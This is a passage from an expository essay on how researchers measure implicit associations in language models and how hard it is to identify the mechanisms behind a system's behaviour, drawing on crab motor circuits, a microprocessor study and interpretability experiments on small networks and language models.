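Developers also train models to decline some requests, and a model may refuse a test about gender. Cohen and Kincaid designed a test that separates refusals from associations in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026). It is closer to the human version because every word has a correct answer. The model sees one word, such as "salary", and chooses between two pairs of categories. The pairs might be "male and career" and "female and family" in the easy condition, and "female and career" and "male and family" in the hard condition. Since "salary" is a career word, the correct choice is always the pair that contains "career".

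Cohen and Kincaid first estimated how often each model gave a valid answer. Then, using only the valid answers, they subtracted the share of correct answers in the hard condition from the share in the easy one. If a model refused to answer 8 of the 80 words in the hard condition but got every other word right, counting refusals as mistakes would give it a difference of 10 percentage points, even though no association had caused a wrong answer.

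They gave each model 320 trials, 80 for each combination of topic and condition:

| Model | Valid answers | Difference, gender and career | Difference, gender and science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 318 of 320 | 8.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 320 of 320 | 1.7 points | 0.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 300 of 320 | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |

Claude's largest difference was about seven more mistakes on 80 words, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 17.3 percentage points. The differences for GPT-5 were too small to distinguish from zero.

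Excluding refusals could still hide a difference between the conditions. GPT-5 gave no valid answer to 5 of the 80 words in each condition. If it would have got all five wrong in the hard condition and all five right in the easy one, the missing answers would have hidden a difference of about 6 points, not far below Claude's. This is unlikely because the number of missing answers was the same in both conditions, but the valid answers alone cannot rule it out. The ranking may also partly reflect the effect that Apsel and Jones found in other GPT and Claude models, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before answering by default and Claude Sonnet 4 does not.

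### What a score can mean

Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost the maximum for careers and family on Bai's test, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 made only a few extra mistakes on Cohen and Kincaid's. The tests differ more than the models do. When a word has a correct answer, an association can show up only by causing a mistake, so there is little to measure in models that almost never make mistakes. People rarely make mistakes either, which is why the human test measures speed.

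Models have no equivalent of a human reaction time. As Andric (2025) notes in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, researchers have to use the choice itself. A choice shows which option the model picked, but not how strongly the model favored it. Suppose a model gives Ben a probability of 51 percent after each career word and Julia 51 percent after each family word. If the program always takes the more likely name, the score is 1. If it picks names in proportion to their probabilities, the average score is 0.02. The association is equally weak in both cases. Investigators could avoid this problem if they could see the probabilities, but companies do not always reveal them.

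The pairing test also shows the model the whole list at once, so it may notice the categories and sort by them. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) checked whether people do this in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. They asked 40 people to pair words from Straattaal, a Dutch street slang with many words from immigrant languages, and their standard Dutch equivalents with names such as Mohamed or Thomas. In 100 of the 160 tests, the person gave every slang word to the name that suggested a migration background and every standard word to the other name. The researchers concluded that people had spotted the categories and applied a rule, so the test measured deliberate answers given indirectly, not automatic associations. They doubt that the distinction between automatic and deliberate thought applies to models.

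They gave an extended version to seven models, set to do little or no reasoning. Scores ranged from 0.05 for Qwen 3 to 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5.1 at 0.80. Wording changed the results substantially. Naming the language varieties and ethnic categories in the prompt raised scores by about 0.36, and telling a model to answer as a Straattaal user lowered them. A high score doesn't necessarily show prejudice, since a model could get one just by having read who uses the slang. Critics of the human test similarly object that it measures knowledge of a culture.

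A low score is at least as hard to interpret. The link may be weak, later training may have taught the model not to act on it in situations that resemble a test, or the model may not know the words. For GPT and Claude models with reasoning, the scores that went past zero and the unchanged scores for non-social words point to suppression. When a model has only one low score and no comparison, as GPT-5 does in Cohen and Kincaid's experiment, we can't tell from its answers which explanation is right. Cohen and Kincaid therefore treat the absence of a difference as a failure to detect an association, not as proof of fairness.

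A suppressed association that came back in ordinary use would matter more than the test score. The evidence on how well the scores predict other behaviour is mixed. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), the blogger Jessica notes that the associations in Bai's experiments predicted the models' decisions in related tasks. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of clinical decisions, models had to judge one patient favourably and another unfavourably. About 66 percent of the valid decisions disadvantaged the patient from the marginalised group, whereas an even-handed model would average 50 percent. This bias was weaker than the bias in the word associations.

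Andric tested 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on whether they sort words like "generous" under "other-interest" and words like "greedy" under "self-interest". The average score was 0.87. The scores correlated at only 0.22 with how often the same models chose the unselfish option in 17 dilemmas. With 24 models, the true correlation could lie anywhere between −0.19 and 0.57. Many scores were also close to the maximum, which makes a correlation harder to detect. In addition, a model can sort "generous" correctly just by knowing what the word means.

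All of these models are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026, and the eight whose hidden states Schiekiera and colleagues examined are also much smaller. High scores persisted into late 2025 in GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least on a topic that safety training may have covered less thoroughly than gender.

For models with published weights, researchers can look for a suppressed association directly by measuring how close "Ben" is to "career" in the hidden states. Abramski and colleagues warn that such internal measures do not always agree with the bias in a model's output. Closeness in the hidden states does not show that the model uses the association to choose a name. Schiekiera and colleagues propose a stronger test, in which researchers change or remove particular activations and check whether the model's choices shift as predicted.

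## Circuits that respond alike but work differently

Two language models can give identical scores even when their hidden states have different arrangements. Biologists have found a similar ambiguity in a much smaller system, the group of nerve cells that moves a crab's stomach. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* describes this group, the *stomatogastric ganglion*, as 26 to 30 neurons that produce two rhythms. The faster one, the *pyloric rhythm*, repeats about once a second in three steps:

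1. A pacemaker, made up of one AB neuron and two PD neurons with strong electrical links, fires a burst of spikes. This silences the other cells.
2. When the inhibition fades, the LP neuron rebounds with a burst of its own.
3. The PY neurons rebound a little later, and then the pacemaker fires again.

Lobsters have the same rhythm. The circuit has few cells and a regular output, so researchers can study how precise the strengths of its connections must be to keep the rhythm going.

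### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, answered this question with a computer model of three neurons (one for the pacemaker, one LP and one PY) and seven inhibitory connections. They gave each connection a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens, a unit of electrical conductance, and also tried 1 for the three connections onto PY. At 0 there is no connection, and 100 is enough to hold the receiving cell near a fixed voltage. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different mixtures of *ion channels*, the pores that let current through a cell's membrane. They simulated all 5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000 circuits.

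| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| The three neurons burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| 15 timing features also match those of real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 15 features include the lengths of the cycle, each burst and the gaps between bursts. A feature matched if it lay within two standard deviations of its average in recordings from 99 lobsters.

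The 452,516 matching circuits had very little else in common. All 150 combinations of neuron versions appeared among them. Six of the seven connections took every strength that Prinz and colleagues had tried, from no connection to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 percent of the matching circuits, and it is also weak in real animals.

A tolerance of two standard deviations is loose, since it allows cycles from about 1 to 2 seconds long. Prinz and colleagues therefore picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and looked for others within 10 percent of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 such circuits, respectively. Within each group, most connections still covered the whole range of strengths, but the groups used different pacemakers. The rhythm is thus good evidence about the pacemaker and the LP-to-PY connection, but gives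 little evidence about the rest.

The neuroscientists Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, challenged the conclusion that real circuits vary this much, and discussed whether databases of simulations are adequate for answering the question. A database can show that a very different circuit would work, but not that any animal has one. Prinz and colleagues also pointed out that chemical signals in the animal switch the circuit between several rhythms. A circuit that has to produce all of them may be able to vary less than one that produces a single rhythm.

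### Real animals and heat

Recordings from animals show that the underlying parts do vary. Goaillard (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, reported that each burst started and ended at about the same points in the cycle from crab to crab. The most variable event, the start of the PY burst, had a standard deviation of only 5 percent of a cycle. But *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* cites measurements in which RNA levels for particular ion channels varied up to fivefold between crab neurons. These levels correlated with the measured conductances, so the variation extended to the working channels.

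The levels for certain pairs of channels also rose and fell together. This suggests that cells compensate for a change in one channel by changing another, and that animals use only some of the channel combinations that work in the simulations.

Averaging across animals can be misleading if parts of a circuit compensate for each other. Suppose a circuit works only when the strengths of two connections multiply to 12. One animal has strengths of 2 and 6, and another has 6 and 2. Both circuits work, but a circuit with the average strengths, 4 and 4, would fail because they multiply to 16.

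Heat tests these circuits in a way that ordinary recordings do not, because temperature affects every process in a cell by a different amount. The crab *Cancer borealis* lives through daily swings between about 8 and 24°C. *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes* (2012) describes the relative timing of the bursts as remarkably constant between 7 and 23°C, although crabs with different circuits might be expected to react differently.

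Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the pacemaker with drugs, warmed it from 7 to 31°C, and built models of it. Models that behaved very similarly at 11°C diverged greatly at high temperatures. They failed in one of two ways, both of which resembled failures in real preparations. Which way a model failed depended on its exact settings at 11°C.

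An animal's history can also create differences that show up only at high temperatures. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* describes crabs from the winter of 2011–2012, when the sea where researchers collected them was 6 to 8°C warmer than normal. Their rhythm ran at a normal speed at low temperatures but did not collapse until 36 or 37°C, far higher than the team had seen in earlier years.

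So the crab circuits respond alike only under the usual conditions. Their overall input-output behaviour differs, which makes them easier to tell apart than Ashby's wheel and coil. Heat can show that two circuits differ without showing which connection is responsible. A more specific stimulus helps to identify the connection. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* cites work in which injecting current into one neuron shifted the timing of a rhythm and revealed the strengths of connections between individual cells.

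### A microprocessor on the laboratory bench

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether someone who can record and disturb every part of a circuit can work out how it operates. They used the MOS 6502, the processor of the Commodore 64 home computer. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced all the connections between its 3,510 transistors, and written a simulator that computes the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. The simulator was too slow to play the games for long, so they studied only how the games started up.

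Engineers already know how the chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, and a *decoder* turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. An arithmetic unit adds or subtracts numbers held in small stores called *registers*, one of which is the *accumulator*. Then the cycle repeats. Jonas and Kording compared this description with the results of seven standard analyses:

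| Analysis | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | Several "types", such as transistors that store a value and transistors that invert a signal | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games and 385 stopped one or two | Transistors carry out simple functions such as adding, and none is specific to a game |
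| Relate each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly preferred certain brightnesses | The five examples have no direct connection with brightness |
| Compare the switching of 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, strong coordination in the group | Very simple interactions can produce this pattern |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions, much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
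| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity | Some real influences, such as registers on the accumulator | The accumulator also affects the registers, which the test missed in *Pitfall* |
| Compress all the activity into six signals | Signals that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both exist, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

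The removal experiment can lead to a wrong conclusion even when its result is correct. If *Donkey Kong* were the only tested game that had to add two numbers in a particular way as it started, removing one transistor from the adding circuit would stop only that game. An investigator might call it the Donkey Kong transistor, although an untested game could need it too. Each game uses many functions at once, so its failure does not show which function the transistor served. Jonas and Kording suggested that the experiment could have worked better if the chip had performed the same mathematical operation at every step.

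"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tested neuroscience methods on a chip whose true wiring diagram was known. The diagram was good enough to reproduce the chip's behaviour, so missing data and rival diagrams were not a problem. But none of the analyses organised the 3,510 transistors into a hierarchy of larger units, such as an adder made of gates or a register made of many transistors. The paper concludes that current methods may fall short "regardless of the amount of data".

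In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison with brains "provocative, but misleading", because brains vary their responses to the same situation and have far more redundancy than a chip. Jonas and Kording accepted the need for care in generalising, but many of the differences make the chip easier to analyse. The chip has no randomness in its behaviour and only one kind of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. An analysis that needs a more modular system might still work better on a brain, as they conceded about relating a cell's activity to a stimulus.

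Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* also questions whether the brain can be described module by module, as an engineer would describe a chip. Nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy would summarise it at all. If it wouldn't, failing to find a hierarchy might be the correct result.

Other writers drew lessons about method from the experiment. *Neuroscience needs behavior* uses it to question whether examining neurons is the best way to infer the processes that govern behaviour. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which roles, as current research on the insides of AI systems often does. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that a successful explanation should represent the computation both faithfully and economically.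 The chip's complete wiring diagram is faithful but far too long to meet that standard.

### Two networks that no output can separate

The rival crab circuits respond differently when hot, but sometimes an experimenter can prove that the allowed stimuli will never separate two systems. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pair, built from small noisy units that are each on or off. One is a *recurrent* network, where signals can loop back to units they have already passed through, and its input reaches the output through all the other units. The other is a feed-forward chain, where the input follows a single path. If the experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, every output has exactly the same probability in both networks.

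No number of such trials can tell the networks apart, but recording one inner unit can, because that unit behaves differently in the two networks after the first step. Even with a sensor that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the recordings favour the right network by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials on average. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

The match holds only at that delay and can fail in a different recording. But He and colleagues proved that for every recurrent network and any delay chosen in advance, there is a feed-forward network with the same responses. Similarly, for any finite experiment on a machine, Moore could construct a different machine that would give the same results.

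The two networks also differ in *integrated information*, or φ, a measure of how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain. One disputed theory identifies φ with consciousness. He and colleagues took no side on the theory and used φ as a test case because behaviour does not determine it.

### What it costs to settle a claim

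The figure of 17 trials comes from a general rule about evidence. Suppose a recorded unit is on with probability p in system A and probability q in system B, and the true system is A. Each trial then adds, on average,

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of A. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3. Here are three invented cases:

| Unit is on in A | Unit is on in B | Evidence per trial | Trials needed |
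|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 80% | 75% | 0.007 | about 430 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.193 | about 16 |

The first row is like the output of He's two networks, and the last row is close to the inner unit, which supplies about 3/17 = 0.18 per trial.

A claim about a mechanism usually has more than one rival. Someone who asserts that φ is above 0.5 has to rule out every mechanism for which it is not. The hardest to rule out is the one whose responses are most like those of the true mechanism. He and colleagues define D* as the evidence per trial against that closest rival, when the experimenter divides the trials among the available measurements in the best way. If D* is 0, no experiment of the allowed kind can establish the claim. If D* is positive, a procedure that is certain to confirm the claim in the end, and that wrongly confirms a false one with probability at most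 α, needs on average at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials. For α = 5 percent the numerator is again about 3. An experimenter who knows nothing about the mechanism beforehand can come as close as desired to this minimum when α is very small.

The number of trials needed to confirm a claim depends on how close the network is to a point where the answer would change, not on the margin by which the claim holds. Suppose a researcher claims that some set of three components is enough to carry out a task, meaning that it succeeds on more than 90 percent of inputs. If the best set of three succeeds on 95 percent, confirming the claim takes at least about 180 trials. If it succeeds on 90.1 percent, the claim is equally true, but the minimum is about 540,000. A drop of another tenth of a percentage point would change the answer from three components to four or more. He and colleagues call such points cliffs.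 They also found them in φ, where a claim could hold by a margin of 0.39 bits and still take more and more trials to confirm as the network approached a cliff.

### Equal accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues then looked for the smallest working circuit in trained networks. They used an *interchange intervention*:

1. Run the network on two inputs that require different answers, a base and a donor.
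2. Run the base input again, but replace the activity of a chosen set of components with their activity from the donor run.
3. Count a success if the network now gives the donor's answer.

If a set succeeds on more than 90 percent of pairs, it carries the information that decides the answer. The circuit size is the size of the smallest such set.

Thirty small recurrent networks were trained to track whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. All 30 were right every time, but ten had a two-unit circuit, nineteen a three-unit circuit and one a four-unit circuit.

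For language models, one task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". The components were attention heads. Ten versions of a model called Pythia-160m, trained in the same way from different random starting points, reached between 91 and 99 percent accuracy. Their circuits differed:

| Attention heads needed, out of 144 | Training runs |
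|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 (the smallest set found) | 1 |

Some of these differences could be small, since heads that succeed on 89 and 91 percent of pairs fall on opposite sides of the threshold. But the best single head carried the answer on 99.4 percent of prompts in one run and 23.6 percent in another, a difference that would show up under any reasonable threshold. The circuit also changed during training. In the most closely tracked run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent after step 20,000, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent.

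Models that use different sets of heads may still use the same method. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size, even as different components took over its steps. He's experiment counts heads, so it shows that accuracy does not determine where a computation happens, but it is weaker evidence about whether the steps differ.

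Researchers commonly estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and accept the estimate. According to He and colleagues, this method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000. Their own procedure keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough. Before running it on seven larger language models, they stated each claim and predicted how many interventions it would need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and the number fell within the predicted range 89 percent of the time. These figures exclude the search for promising circuits, which took 8 million interventions, compared with 340,000 for the tests.

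### Intervening on hidden parts

Recordings from inside a system may not be enough to tell circuits apart if some parts remain hidden. In one of He's networks with two hidden units, recordings of any length depended only on the product of the two units' *fidelities*, where 1 means perfectly reliable and 0 means no better than a coin toss. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 gave the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, because both products are 0.32. This symmetry is like those among a network's weights, but setting one hidden unit directly in a single intervention was enough to break it.

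In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to three theories of how a brain makes decisions. Each theory treats the state of a decision as a position that changes over time. In a *point attractor*, the position always drifts back to one resting point, which incoming evidence can move. In a *line attractor*, the position stays wherever the evidence has pushed it. In a *bistable well*, it settles at one of two resting points, one for each choice. All three can produce recordings that look the same.

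A simplified example shows why stimulation helps. Suppose the position is resting at 1 in all three systems, and the bistable system has valleys at 1 and −1. The experimenter moves the position and waits:

| System | After a push to 0.4 | After a push to −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Point attractor | returns to 1 | returns to 1 |
| Line attractor | stays at 0.4 | stays at −0.4 |
| Bistable well | returns to 1 | moves to −1 |

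Without a push, all three stay at 1. The smaller push picks out only the line attractor, and the larger one separates all three.

Tolle and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the noise and the measurements, interventions make it possible to identify the hidden variables and the rules by which they change, up to the order of the variables and the scale and starting point of each. One condition is that for any two hidden variables, some intervention affects exactly one of them. Each intervention must also replace the value of any variable it targets, so that the value no longer depends on that variable's past.

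They then simulated the three decision systems, with stimulation at random moments, and fitted two kinds of model to the results. A linear model recovered the point and line attractors but merged the two valleys of the bistable system into one. A nonlinear model recovered all three. The stimulation therefore helped only when the class of candidate models included the true system.

Researchers have so far chosen between the theories only in simulation. Using real recordings from a macaque's prefrontal cortex and from inside human brains, Tolle and colleagues found that the fitted model could predict responses to electrical stimulation that were not used to fit it. In the human data, the test included a site left out of the fitting. Predicting these responses is a harder test than predicting ordinary activity, but it does not establish which theory of decisions is true. An electrode in living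 tissue also affects many cells at once, so it may not replace one hidden variable as cleanly as the theorem requires.

Removing a part can also mislead. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupted singing, while permanently destroying it caused problems that soon passed. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that depend on its signals. Someone who saw only the first result would probably have concluded that the region was essential for song.

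Comparing several interventions is a better way to distinguish such circuits. In mice that had to remember which movement to make, silencing a motor area in one half of the brain disturbed activity there, but the activity recovered quickly afterwards. When researchers silenced the area in both halves, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each half could therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other.

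### Several explanations for the same insides

Researchers who study artificial networks can record and change any number in them, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that even this much access is often not enough to single out one explanation. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions of the salmon's brain appeared active by chance.

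A neural network with random weights, which has learned nothing, is the equivalent of the dead fish. In one demonstration, a simple classifier using the internal activity of a random version of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance. Presumably the random network had scrambled the words without destroying all the information in them.

The remedy is to run the same analysis on many random networks. If B of them are tested and m do at least as well as the trained network, the probability of such a result by chance is estimated as

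(1 + m) / (B + 1)

If four of 100 random networks match the trained one, this is 5/101, or about 5 percent. In the experiment on film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the 100 random networks. On a second task, identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable.

This check removes explanations that would fit anything, but it cannot choose between several that fit the trained network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two sources of this ambiguity. The first is *underspecification*, in which the data are too few or too limited to separate the candidates. Restricting the candidate class helps with that. The second is *overdetermination*, in which the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour on its own.

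A lamp with two parallel wires is overdetermined, because either wire alone can keep it lit. If an investigator cuts only the first wire, the lamp stays on, so the second wire seems to explain the light. If they cut only the second, the first seems to explain it. Both explanations are partly right and equally simple, so a preference for the simpler one does not help. Cutting both wires shows that the lamp needs at least one of them, but an investigator who stopped after the first cut would have named only one. Language models have similar backup paths, which can take over when a researcher switches off a component.

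Some researchers try to find the one algorithm they believe a network implements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that even if such an algorithm exists, they can claim to have found it only if the evidence rules out the alternatives. Otherwise, they should report all the explanations that fit. Running fewer tests on the network can only increase the number of these explanations, while a wider range of interventions may reduce it.

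He and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by claiming that some set of at most two heads is enough, without specifying which set. One working example establishes that claim. Showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions when the smaller sets included every pair of heads in a model. Showing that only one set works also requires checking the others. He and colleagues checked every pair of the 144 heads in each of five small models built like GPT-2, and found exactly one pair in each model that was enough. This identifies the pair of whole heads that is enough under their threshold and for their sentences, but it doesn't show what each head computes or whether a smaller part of each would be enough.
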